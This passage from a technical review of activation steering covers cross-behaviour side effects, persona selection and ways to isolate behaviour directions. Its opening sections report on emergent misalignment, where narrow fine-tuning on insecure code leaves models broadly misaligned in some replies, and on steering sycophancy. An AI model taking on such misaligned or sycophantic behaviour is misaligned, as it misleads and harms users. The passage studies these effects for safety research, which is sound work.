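To look for such a link, Nadaf gave Qwen2.5-14B identical replies after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as careful. Because the replies were identical, any difference in activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf found the main directions of this difference separately for four topics, including code and sport. The overlap between topics averaged 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces of the same size.

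Removing this subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent of replies to zero, while removing a random subspace made no difference. Adding it to a model without any fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of replies. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could likewise use a model's activations before the narrow fine-tuning to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would become.

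These findings are consistent with narrow and broad misbehaviour sharing a component. But removing Nadaf's subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it did not separate the two. The subspace came from a model that had already been trained for chat, so it may not have formed in pretraining. Nadaf also could not reproduce, in the model's replies, the contrast between fine-tuning on insecure code and fine-tuning on the educational version, which is set in a security course. Misalignment rates were 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 per cent for the educational version.

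### Does training select a persona?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains couplings between behaviours through personas, the people and fictional characters that a model learns to imitate during pretraining. Later training refines one of these personas, the assistant. On this view, training a model to write insecure code leads to other misconduct because "a person who does one is more likely to do the other". Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then claimed that the United States has 38 states. The same reasoning applies, since someone who uses those names probably lives in the nineteenth century.

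The formal version of the persona selection model treats each training example as evidence. Personas that would probably have given the reply gain weight, and the others lose it. Suppose 1 per cent of programmers are malicious and insert unrequested flaws in half their programs, while other programmers do so in 1 per cent of theirs. One program with an unrequested flaw raises the probability that its programmer is malicious from 1 to 34 per cent, and a second by the same programmer raises it to 96 per cent. If the user asked for the flaw and every programmer would comply, the probability stays at 1 per cent. This matches the finding that models trained on insecure code do not become broadly misaligned when the training prompts request such code.

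This is the co-occurrence argument with the persona as the latent factor. In the earlier example, the deferential half of speakers agree and flatter 1.5 times as often as average, and the other speakers do each half as often as average. A speaker who agrees is therefore deferential with probability 0.75. The expected rate of flattery for that speaker is 0.75 × 1.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.25 times the average, the same ratio to chance as the co-occurrence count gives. The persona and co-occurrence accounts make the same prediction because a model can learn what deferential people do only from the behaviours that appear together in text.

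Persona selection predicts that two behaviours will become coupled when the same kind of person shows both, even in separate passages. Appearing together in a passage should not be enough. Persona selection also explains why context can break a coupling even when the behaviours appear just as often. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) combines the co-occurrence and persona accounts. It argues that if every example in a narrow dataset comes from one persona, fine-tuning makes that persona more likely for every prompt, including prompts on unrelated topics.

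Other results are harder to explain by persona selection. *Story Imprinting* argues that third-person stories about humans are not evidence about the assistant, and that no persona from pretraining is likely to mention bees when told not to do something. It proposes instead that the model reaches a similar internal state in the story and in the chat, and then continues in the same way. This fits the co-occurrence argument more directly, because the state can combine helpfulness with any other feature that came before the quirk. Marks and colleagues might reply that a model can learn about its assistant from documents as well as from example conversations. They cite a model that learned to answer in German as "Pangolin" after only reading that Pangolin answers in German. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability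 to keep personas apart, in which case some of the broad misbehaviour would not come from selecting a persona.

Angles may still help to predict how far a trained behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 120 models, each under a single system prompt, and measured how much more often the trained behaviour appeared under that prompt than under others. Before training, they measured the cosine similarity between the average activation under each prompt and the average with no prompt. When the similarity was lower, the behaviour tended to be more confined to its training prompt, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B.

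They also changed this distance directly. Training the model to give its default replies under a "playful" prompt nearly aligned the two averages. When the model later learned sycophancy under the playful prompt, sycophancy was only 5.6 points more common there than elsewhere, compared with 26 points without the extra step. But the gap also shrank to 16.9 points after a control step that hardly changed the distance, so some of the effect came from additional training. The experiment also tested one behaviour in several contexts rather than two behaviours.

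An experiment could distinguish the persona account from plain co-occurrence by varying which character shows each behaviour. In one set of stories, a single character would both agree and flatter, but in different passages. In another, one character would agree and another would flatter in the same passage. If the persona account is right, only the first set should couple the behaviours. Measuring the cosine between the two behaviours' directions before and after training on each set would also show whether the coupling changes it.

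## Measured side effects of steering

Steering experiments on sycophancy tracked only two or three behaviours at a time, so they would have missed side effects on any others. To find out how common side effects are, researchers need to steer many behaviours and measure even more. Ong and colleagues did this for 67 behaviours in the open models Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

### Building the cross-effect matrix

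The 67 behaviours cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. Examples include empathy, using analogies and being careful with numbers. For each behaviour, Ong and colleagues computed a direction as the difference in means from about 50 pairs of prompts. They used a direction as a source only if steering along it reliably changed the behaviour it was made for. This left 52 source directions in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen, while all 67 behaviours remained targets.

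A behaviour can change only where it could appear, so the researchers used 16 prompts of each of six kinds: ambiguous requests, coding tasks, questions about a document, messages from upset users, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. For each direction, they found the widest range of strengths at which the replies stayed coherent, chose five evenly spaced strengths in that range, and generated four replies to every prompt at each strength. Across 67 behaviours and 96 prompts, this produced about 128,000 replies per model. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each reply for all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

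The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each source and a column for each target. To compute an entry, the researchers fitted a straight line to the target's scores on each prompt. Its slope is

slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²,

where α is the steering strength, ᾱ its average and s the score. The entry is the average slope over all prompts. Suppose steering towards short answers at strengths −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 gives scores for examples of 3.0, 2.8, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2. The slope is −0.2, and multiplying it by the width of the range, 4, gives a total change of −0.8 points.

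Ong and colleagues call a source and target coupled if the average slope differs from zero by more than variation between prompts can explain, after correcting for thousands of comparisons.

### How widely one push spreads

Between 33 and 50 per cent of the behaviour pairs were coupled, so steering one behaviour typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some changes were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative (unrequested suggestions and next steps) by 1.09 points. The number of behaviours affected also varied widely depending on which one was steered. In the same model, steering initiative changed 36 others, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed nine.

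Steering along random directions moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so the side effects do not come from disturbing the model in general. The side effects were also repeatable, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.86 between matrices computed from two separate halves of the prompts.

The evidence that many scores move together is stronger than the evidence for what any particular score measures. A second judge model agreed closely with the first, but a human rater's rankings met the researchers' standard of agreement for only four of the 15 behaviours checked.

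A single axis accounts for about 64 per cent of the variance in each matrix. Initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching are at one end, and punchy and minimal answers are at the other. Many directions thus also make replies more elaborate or more terse. Length alone does not explain this, because the axis still accounted for 71 to 76 per cent of the variance after the researchers adjusted the scores for length. In roughly half of the coupled pairs, most of the side effect lay outside this axis.

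### Behaviours that appear together in ordinary replies

The elaboration axis resembles what we would expect from the co-occurrence argument. Writers who explain things at length also tend to give examples and suggest next steps, so a latent factor such as a teacher's manner could link these behaviours in training text.

Ong and colleagues also scored replies that the models wrote without steering. These scores allow a rough test of whether side effects simply follow co-occurrence, in which case behaviours that rise and fall together in ordinary replies should also respond together to steering. The evidence for this is weak. The main axis of the unsteered scores accounted for only 9 to 10 per cent of their variance, and the behaviours' positions on it correlated at only 0.05 to 0.27 with their positions on the steering axis. For 26 sources in Gemma-3-4B, the similarity between two behaviours'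 scores in unsteered replies did not predict how strongly steering coupled them.

This counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which steering reproduces the combinations of behaviours that a model usually shows. Training text could still have an influence, because nobody counted how often the behaviours occur together in it. Chat training may have changed which behaviours occur together, and a model's replies to a fixed set of prompts are a narrow sample of what it has learned.

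### Opposite effects and the limits of cosine

Steering towards either of two behaviours can affect the other, and the two effects can have opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Opposite signs occurred in 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs in which both effects were significant. A stricter test confirmed 174 of the 182 opposite-sign pairs that had enough data.

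Ong and colleagues then tested how well cosines predict the matrix. They left out one behaviour at a time, fitted a straight line relating cosine to coupling for the others, and used it to predict the omitted behaviour's row and column.

| Share of coupling variance explained | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | 6% | 1% | 19% |
| Best variant of cosine | 22% | 23% | 19% |

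The best variant in the Gemma models first rescaled the activation space to correct for steering directions that all point roughly the same way. This correction made the predictions worse in Qwen, so a researcher would need the measured matrix to know which variant to use.

The symmetry of cosine cannot fully explain its poor performance. A symmetric measure must get one of the two signs wrong in every opposite-signed pair, but it could get all the other signs right. It could therefore correctly predict 87 to 91 per cent of the signs among mutually significant pairs.

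Cosine also does not measure how easily each target changes, so two targets at the same angle from a steering direction can change by very different amounts. The target's identity alone explains 34 to 49 per cent of the variation in effect size, compared with 5 to 15 per cent for the source's identity. In Gemma-3-4B, for instance, initiative and giving examples are the targets of many of the strongest effects.

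### What later layers read

The angle between two directions describes their relationship at one layer, but side effects depend on what later layers do with the activation. In the first example of agreement and flattery, steering agreement changed the flattery reading if later layers projected onto the flattery direction, but not if they corrected for the overlap. Real models may fall between these two cases or outside them.

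Let u and v be the directions for agreement and flattery, both of length one, with cosine c. We can write the reader, meaning the vector that later layers use to measure flattery, as

r = v − k·c·u,

where k measures how far it corrects for the overlap. Adding t·u to the activation then changes the flattery reading by t·c(1 − k). The table uses a cosine of 0.6 and t = 1.

| Correction for overlap, k | Change in the flattery reading |
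|---|---|
| None (0) | +0.6 |
| Half (0.5) | +0.3 |
| Full (1) | 0 |
| Too much (1.5) | −0.3 |

In the last case, steering towards agreement lowers flattery, but steering towards flattery still raises agreement by 0.6 if later layers compute agreement by projecting onto u. The two side effects have opposite signs even though the angle between the agreement and flattery directions is the same for both.

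Training pushes later layers to correct for overlap, since interference causes prediction errors. But in the Wikipedia autoencoders, interference could supply part of the correct reading when features usually appeared together. Later layers might therefore leave more of the overlap uncorrected for behaviours that often co-occur. Co-occurrence would then affect side effects through how later layers read the behaviours' directions, as well as through the angle between those directions.

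The layers in between also transform the push. If a matrix W approximates this transformation, a push along u reaches the reader as W·u, and the side effect is t(r·W·u). In the earlier example of perpendicular directions, W turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.5) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged, so steering agreement affects flattery, but steering flattery does not affect agreement.

The direction used to detect a concept can be nearly orthogonal to the direction that makes a model write its name. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, computed difference-in-means directions for mathematical concepts such as "ring" and "field" in two reasoning models, then found the direction that most strongly makes the model write each concept's name. For concepts with one-token names, the cosines between the two directions ranged from −0.08 to 0.11.

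Steering along a concept's difference-in-means direction raised the probe's reading for that concept by up to 0.21 standard deviations, but a judge model detected no change in how much the text was about the concept. Inserting one sentence about the concept raised the reading by only 0.15, and the judge did detect that change. A shift in a probe's reading therefore does not by itself establish a side effect in the text. For emotions, the average cosines were higher but still small, at 0.06 and 0.09. The comparison involves writing a single word, so it may not apply to behaviours that span a whole reply.

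Side effects can arise even in the final conversion to word probabilities. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) discusses the context "He is my", which could be followed by "father", "mother" or "friend". A model converts each word's score into a probability by raising e to that score and dividing by the total for all words. Suppose steering lowers the score of "father", raises that of "mother", and leaves that of "friend" at zero because its vector is perpendicular to the steering direction. The probability of "friend" can still change, because the total can change.

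| Scores for father, mother, friend | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, −2, 0 | 86.7% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| 0, 0, 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| −2, 2, 0 | 1.6% | 86.7% | 11.7% |

Halfway through the steering, the probability of "friend" has almost tripled, although steering never changed its score. Similarly, when Park and colleagues steered verbs towards the third person in Gemma-3-4B, unrelated words such as "to" became more probable. They attribute this to adding a probe to an activation, which treats the probe as a displacement when it is actually a rule for measuring activations. Their analysis applies to the last activation, from which the model computes probabilities directly.

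### Forecasting side effects without steering

Ong and colleagues turned the idea of a reader into a forecast. They trained a probe for each target behaviour at a layer four or five layers after the steering layer. They also fitted a linear map, W, that predicts activations at the later layer from those at the steering layer. Both came from 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model. If v_i is the steering direction for source i and r_j is the probe for target j, the predicted effect is

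(W·v_i) · r_j.

The forecast uses the source behaviour's steering direction and the target behaviour's probe, so it can differ when the two behaviours swap roles. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for held-out sources, using only targets with reliable probes.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
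| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Estimated ceiling from measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Modelling the reader and the intervening layers therefore helps, but most of the predictable pattern remains unexplained.

The forecast predicted the right sign for 68 to 78 per cent of the tenth of effects it expected to be strongest, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine did nearly as well, with the right sign for 66 to 75 per cent of its own top tenth, and the difference was within the range of chance in all three models. The forecast's clearer advantages are that it ranks side effects better and covers targets that have no working steering direction.

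It also misses many large effects. Its top tenth contained only about a fifth of the largest effects, although it had the right sign for at least 90 per cent of those. A simple ranking of targets by their average response to other sources found large effects more accurately, but it requires an already measured matrix.

Most of the error comes from the probes. Replacing the map's prediction with the actual change in activations after steering helped little, but fitting the probes to measured side effects instead of ordinary text raised the correlation for left-out sources in Gemma-3-4B from 0.33 to 0.65. So the best probe for predicting side effects differs from the best probe for recognising a behaviour in ordinary replies.

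### Side effects on safety tests

In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured side effects with established tests instead of one judge's scores. Their benchmark covers nine areas with 18 datasets: refusal, two kinds of bias, two kinds of hallucination (false or unsupported statements), social behaviours, reasoning, honesty and factuality, and moral and political judgement. They steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on the first five areas, using five methods that differ in how they compute a direction and whether they add or remove it.

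Their measure of entanglement is

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)²),

where y and y′ are the scores before and after steering on each dataset outside the targeted area. If three scores change by +0.10, −0.10 and +0.02, the entanglement is about 0.08, whereas the plain average change is less than 0.01. Squaring stops gains and losses from cancelling, but it also means that an improvement counts as entanglement.

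All five methods had substantial side effects, even though the researchers had discarded settings that greatly changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy, were the most vulnerable, worsening by up to 76 per cent. Reasoning changed much less. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers, by up to 25 per cent to the right in one case and 28 per cent to the left in another. Interventions that weakened refusals often affected moral judgement.

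Different steering vectors for the same target can have different side effects. In Llama, two methods aimed at reducing unsupported claims had opposite effects on how often the model contradicted a text it had been given. Side effects therefore depend on the particular intervention as well as on the two behaviours involved. Siu and colleagues measured some behaviours, such as sycophancy, without steering them, so their design does not allow a full comparison of effects in both directions.

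Side effects also depend on the strength of steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models. As steering strength increased, the target concept and the side effects generally grew together. No activation-steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a well-written prompt without also causing more damage overall. The side effects measured were mainly losses in fluency, ability and reliability, not changes in other behaviours. Still, the result means that when comparing how selective two methods are, we should hold the effect on the target constant, because weak steering may look selective merely because it changes little.

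### Removing a subspace instead of adding a direction

Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, removed part of the activation instead of adding to it. One experiment concerned agreement with users' statements about geography, history, mathematics, science and matters of opinion. For each topic, they calculated the difference in activations between paired prompts, one encouraging agreement and the other discouraging it. They subtracted the average difference from each pair's difference and kept the two axes along which the results varied most. This subspace therefore describes how the differences vary around their average, not the average difference itself.

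They then removed each subspace from the activations and measured the change in the log odds that the model would agree. A change of −3 divides the odds of agreement by about 20. The table shows the average change over the four topics that were not the target.

| Subspace removed | Gemma-2-9B: same topic | Gemma-2-9B: other topics | Llama-3-8B: same topic | Llama-3-8B: other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
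| Geography | +1.3 | +1.5 | −3.7 | −3.3 |
| History | −3.1 | −2.3 | −4.7 | −3.4 |
| Mathematics | −3.7 | −3.2 | −6.3 | −6.5 |
| Science | +0.4 | +0.5 | −5.8 | −6.1 |
| Opinion | −8.3 | −7.5 | −1.1 | −1.5 |

Removing a topic's subspace affected other topics about as much as the topic itself. The effects were also asymmetric. In Gemma, removing the opinion subspace lowered the log odds of agreement about geography by 7.6, but removing the geography subspace raised the log odds for opinions by 2.3. Categories of refusal were also hard to change separately. Removing random subspaces of the same size had effects 147 to 319 times smaller in that experiment, so the results depended on which two dimensions were removed.

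Overlap between subspaces was again a weak predictor of the size of side effects. For the refusal categories, the correlation was 0.43 in Llama, 0.16 in Gemma and 0.21 in Mistral. Overlap therefore accounted for 18, 3 and 5 per cent of the variance, similar to the figures for plain cosine in the cross-effect matrix.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that effects are larger when a subspace also lies close to the directions most associated with the model's final decision. This fits the agreement results in Llama, where the mathematics and science subspaces come within 11 and 8 degrees of those directions and the opinion subspace only within 32. It does not fit Gemma as well, where the opinion and geography subspaces have similar smallest angles, 44 and 47 degrees, but removing one greatly reduced agreement and removing the other increased it. In several larger models, Sharma and colleagues found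 that wider angles accompanied stronger effects.

The experiment is also a demanding test of selectivity, because the model makes the same choice, to agree or disagree, on every topic. The researchers did not exclude the shared decision component from the subspaces they removed, so broad effects were likely. Their results show that agreement about mathematics is hard to separate from agreement about history, but provide little evidence about whether agreement can be separated from praise.

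### Why sycophancy looked more separable

The number of behaviours measured explains much of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Vennemeyer and colleagues, who reported clean steering of agreement and praise. If steering changes a third of all other behaviours, two others picked at random will both remain unchanged about 45 per cent of the time. If it changes half, this falls to 25 per cent. Steering could therefore leave two measured behaviours unchanged and still affect dozens of others.

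The effect sizes are also closer than they look. The median coupling in the cross-effect matrix is 7 to 8 per cent of the score range. Vennemeyer and colleagues found side effects of 7.9 percentage points in Llama, which would be typical of that matrix, and 1.0 point in Qwen, which would be too small for Ong and colleagues to detect. The comparison is rough because one study measured rates and the other measured average scores.

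Vennemeyer and colleagues used short factual questions to test agreement and replies that began "you are" to test praise, so their tests would hardly have detected the most common side effect, a change from terse to elaborate answers. Ong and colleagues used 96 prompts that invited much more varied replies.

Side effects may also depend on which layer is steered. The directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement almost coincide in early layers and separate only later, so steering can be selective at one layer and not at another. Ong and colleagues steered every behaviour in a model at the same middle layer, which cannot suit all 67 behaviours equally well.

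Their list also has no entry for sycophancy. The closest entry is resistance to a false premise in the user's question, and nothing corresponds to praise. Adding sycophantic agreement and praise to the matrix would test whether they remain separable on open-ended prompts and show which other behaviours change when a model becomes less sycophantic.

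## Isolating a direction for one behaviour

Some side effects of steering come from the model, and others from how researchers computed the direction. To isolate a direction for one behaviour, researchers have to choose examples, compute the direction, remove any remaining overlap with other behaviours, steer with the result and check what changed. Mistakes in choosing examples are the hardest to correct later, because they make separate behaviours appear to overlap inside the model.

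### How a contrast set can create overlap

Suppose a model represents two behaviours, A and B, with perpendicular directions u_A and u_B of length one. A researcher collects examples with and without A, but B appears in 80 per cent of the examples with A and in 20 per cent of those without it. Leaving aside whatever the two groups have in common, their average activations are u_A + 0.8·u_B and 0.2·u_B. The difference in means is

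w_A = u_A + 0.6·u_B.

This vector has length 1.17, so its cosine with u_B is 0.6/1.17 = 0.51. Steering along it adds 0.6 units of B for every unit of A, even though the directions for A and B are perpendicular in the model.

The problem gets worse if the researcher uses the same examples to compute a direction for B. If half the examples show A, then w_B = u_B + 0.6·u_A, and the cosine between w_A and w_B is 1.2/1.36 = 0.88. The table gives results for other imbalances. The imbalance is the share of examples with A that show B minus the share of examples without A that show B.

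| Imbalance | Cosine between w_A and u_B | Cosine between w_A and w_B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

An imbalance of only 0.15 would produce a cosine of about 0.3, which is typical of the cosines Li and colleagues found between personality traits in Llama. Such imbalances arise easily, because behaviours that occur together in ordinary text also occur together in any sample of it, and a language model that writes examples of flattery will probably make many of them agree with the user too.

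The solution is a balanced contrast set, in which B is equally common with and without A. If B appears in half of each group, the averages are u_A + 0.5·u_B and 0.5·u_B, so their difference is u_A. Any other share works too, if it is the same in both groups. Vennemeyer and colleagues balanced their sycophancy data this way by varying praise independently of whether the user's claim was true.

Researchers who cannot collect new examples can compute the difference in means twice, once among the examples with B and once among those without it, and average the two. In the example above, both differences equal u_A. This method requires labels for B and enough examples of all four combinations of A and B. If the two differences point in clearly different directions, the direction for A depends on whether B is present, and no single vector will work well in both cases.

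Balancing cannot separate behaviours that the model itself has merged, for instance because one combination was missing from its training text. It also covers only the properties that somebody thought to label. Ten yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations, so balancing all of them is rarely practical. Writing each example in two versions meant to differ only in the target behaviour avoids much of the problem, but changing the behaviour often changes the length or tone too. Averaging over many pairs cancels random differences but keeps those that all the pairs share.

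*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) argues that the difference between two activations always mixes several concepts, which need not be perpendicular, and that the mixture varies between examples. Two steering vectors at the same angle to the target can then have different effects on the same prompt. If that is right, even a perfectly balanced set of examples gives a direction that works on average but not on every prompt.

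### How much correlation the methods tolerate

Mueller and colleagues tested the effect of confounding the examples for an extraction method to a known degree. They used a grammar to generate about 383,000 sentences, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They then selected sentences so that two properties, such as positive sentiment and the science domain, had a chosen correlation between 0 and 1. The language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, stayed the same throughout, so any additional mixing of concepts came from the examples, as with A and B above.

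The researchers compared probes, which learn from labels, with several kinds of sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder learns, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. For each concept, they found the feature that best matched its label, then measured the match again on 1,007 new sentences in which the concepts were uncorrelated.

Probes did best by a wide margin, so Mueller and colleagues recommend using labels whenever the concepts are known in advance. But most methods, including probes, got worse once the correlation in the training examples exceeded 0.5. The exception was the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from differences between the activations of two sentences. Its scores held steady until the correlation reached 1.

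The researchers gave each probe equal numbers of sentences with and without its concept. This evidently did not prevent the decline, because equal numbers balance the concept but not the properties that accompany it.

A difference in means should be more vulnerable than a probe to correlation between A and B. When each property is present in half the examples, the correlation equals the imbalance in the table above, so the difference in means includes some of B whenever the correlation is above zero. A probe can learn to discount B if enough examples have one property without the other.

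The features that the autoencoders found looked well separated. Most of them predicted only one concept, although each concept was spread across many features, and a probe needed about ten to detect it well. To test whether the concepts could also be changed separately, Mueller and colleagues steered the feature with the greatest estimated influence on each concept. They measured the results with probes in the model's final layer and calculated

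selectivity = |change in the target| / (sum of |changes in the other concepts|),

where each change is in the logarithm of the concept's probability. Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in most conditions, and 0.62 in the best one. A selectivity of 0.3 means that the changes in other concepts add up to more than three times the change in the target. With about eight other values to affect, each would change by about 40 per cent as much as the target.

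Confounded examples do not explain these side effects, because for most autoencoders selectivity was about the same whether the correlation in the training examples was 0.1 or 0.9. The features also did not interfere with one another's effects. Steering two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00. Mueller and colleagues call such features disjoint but not independent, because each has its own predictable effect, which includes changes to concepts it is not supposed to affect.

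The sentences were simple and covered only four concepts. A change in a probe's reading may not be visible in the text. The researchers also set each feature to five times its highest value in the training data, which may have increased the side effects.

### Subtracting the overlap

If two directions still overlap when the contrast set is balanced, researchers can subtract the overlap, as Hahm and colleagues did. If w is the direction for A and b is the direction for B, scaled to length one, the projection formula is

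w' = w − (w·b)·b.

If w also has length one and its cosine with b is c, then the length of w' and its cosine with w are both √(1 − c²). When c is 0.3, removing B changes the direction little, because w' still has a cosine of 0.95 with w. When c is 0.9, that cosine falls to 0.44, so most of what the researcher had identified as A is gone.

When there are several behaviours, projecting out their directions one after another gives results that depend on the order. Symmetric orthogonalisation avoids this by turning all the directions at once, as little as possible, until they are perpendicular to each other. With two directions, each turns by half the required angle. The table compares the methods for two directions.

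| Original cosine between A and B | Projected A with original A | Symmetric A with original A | Symmetric A with original B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

The symmetric method preserves more of A, but the new direction for A is perpendicular only to the new direction for B. It still overlaps with the original direction for B, as the last column shows.

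Projection also shortens the steering vector. If later layers measure A along w, the shortened vector keeps 1 − c² of its original effect on A, which is 91 per cent at a cosine of 0.3 and 19 per cent at 0.9. Scaling the vector back to length one raises the second figure to 44 per cent, but also magnifies any noise or unrelated content it contains.

Subtraction can do harm if the overlap came from a confounded contrast set. In the first example, the computed directions were u_A + 0.6·u_B and u_B + 0.6·u_A. Projecting the second out of the first leaves 0.47·u_A − 0.28·u_B, which has a cosine of −0.51 with u_B. Steering for A with the original direction also raised B, while steering with the projected one lowers B by the same proportion. The symmetric method recovers u_A exactly here, but only because the two directions are contaminated equally. Balancing the examples would have given u_A without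 any correction.

Projecting out a direction can also do harm when the overlap is real, because the effect of steering depends on how later layers read the activation. In the earlier example, agreement had direction (1, 0) and flattery had direction (0.6, 0.8). Projecting flattery out of agreement gives (0.64, −0.48). If later layers read flattery along its own direction, steering with this vector leaves flattery unchanged, as intended. If they use the probe vector (0, 1.25), which already corrects for the overlap, the projection creates a side effect, because the original agreement vector had no effect on flattery and the projected one lowers it by 0.6.

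### Forced orthogonality between personality traits

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) compares the directions for the Big Five personality traits. The cosine was 0.68 between openness and extraversion, −0.55 between agreeableness and neuroticism, and 0.04 between conscientiousness and extraversion, which were almost perpendicular. When the researchers made all five directions perpendicular by projection, steering became substantially weaker, although they give no figures for the drop. They therefore separated only the pairs with cosines above 0.5. They suggest that traits share components that the model needs for coherent text, and that removing these components pushes activations away from their usual range.

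In a follow-up study, *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) also measured the side effects. They compared the original directions in two chat models with five corrected versions. A judge model scored the answers to a personality questionnaire from 1 to 5. The effect of steering is the score after steering upwards minus the score after steering downwards, so it can be at most 4 points. The side effect is the largest change, up or down, in any of the other four traits. The table gives averages over the five steered traits.

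| Directions | Llama-3-8B: target | Llama-3-8B: largest side effect | Ministral-8B: target | Ministral-8B: largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Large overlaps reduced | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fully perpendicular | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The largest side effect was about as big as the intended effect, and making the directions perpendicular reduced it by only 7 per cent in Llama and 15 per cent in Ministral. The strength of steering hardly changed, but Llama's text became less fluent. For openness, fluency fell from 5.0 to about 4.4 with upward steering and from 3.8 to about 2.8 with downward steering.

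The choice of method could explain why the two studies disagree about whether forced orthogonality weakens steering. The follow-up used symmetric orthogonalisation for its fully perpendicular directions. For two directions with a cosine of 0.68, that method leaves each at a cosine of 0.93 with its original, compared with 0.73 for projection. This also makes the remaining side effects less surprising, since each corrected direction would still have a cosine of about 0.37 with the other trait's original direction. The steering was also very strong, and with both effects close to the 4-point maximum, a real improvement in selectivity might not show in the scores.

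Even when Hahm and colleagues projected out the second behaviour's direction completely, steering still produced that behaviour. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports that projecting trait directions out of one another, one at a time, eliminated the geometric overlap but barely changed behaviour. The study's Big Five and Myers–Briggs traits had nearly perpendicular directions from the start, so there was little overlap to remove. An improvised list of traits overlapped more. Other researchers found large overlaps among the Big Five, so the amount of overlap probably depends on the examples and the extraction method as well as the choice of traits.

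Overlapping directions can also be selective without any correction. Feng and colleagues steered a model with their original "nervous" direction, which has a cosine of 0.60 with "careless". The nervousness score rose by 83.8 points out of 100 and the carelessness score by 15.4, or 18 per cent as much. That side effect may be acceptable for some purposes, and projecting out "careless" would have shortened the vector by a fifth. But this is a single pair of traits, chosen because they overlap, and the vector could have had larger effects on other traits.

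### Constraining the intervention

Instead of correcting the direction in advance, researchers can look for the change to the activation that achieves the desired effect with the least disturbance. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, propose a method called COAST. It starts from an activation h and a target direction d, both scaled to length one. Among all activations x of length one that have the required cosine with d, it looks for the one that minimises

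collateral damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h),

where Σ is the average of h·hᵀ over activations from a sample of text. The expression equals the average squared dot product between the change, x − h, and those activations. A change therefore costs more along directions that the model uses heavily.

A simplified example, without the restriction on length, shows how this helps. Let d be (0.8, 0.6), and let the penalty for a change in the second coordinate be nine times the penalty for the same change in the first. Adding d moves the activation one unit along d, with a penalty of 0.8² + 9 × 0.6² = 3.88. Adding (1.18, 0.10) also moves it one unit along d, but the penalty is only 1.47 because most of the change is in the first coordinate.

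In Qwen2.5-14B, collateral damage had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six tests of general ability. Much of this correlation could reflect the strength of steering, which the researchers varied, because stronger steering increases both the damage and the number of errors. For the same steering effect, COAST preserved up to 20 per cent more accuracy than adding a vector in the usual way.

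Weighting directions by Σ had only a very small advantage over Slerp, a simpler method that rotates the activation straight towards the target without changing its length and weights all directions equally. Averaged over steering strengths, the two methods' accuracies differed by less than 0.4 percentage points in all four models. Most of the improvement over ordinary steering therefore seems to come from keeping the length fixed, not from the weights in Σ.

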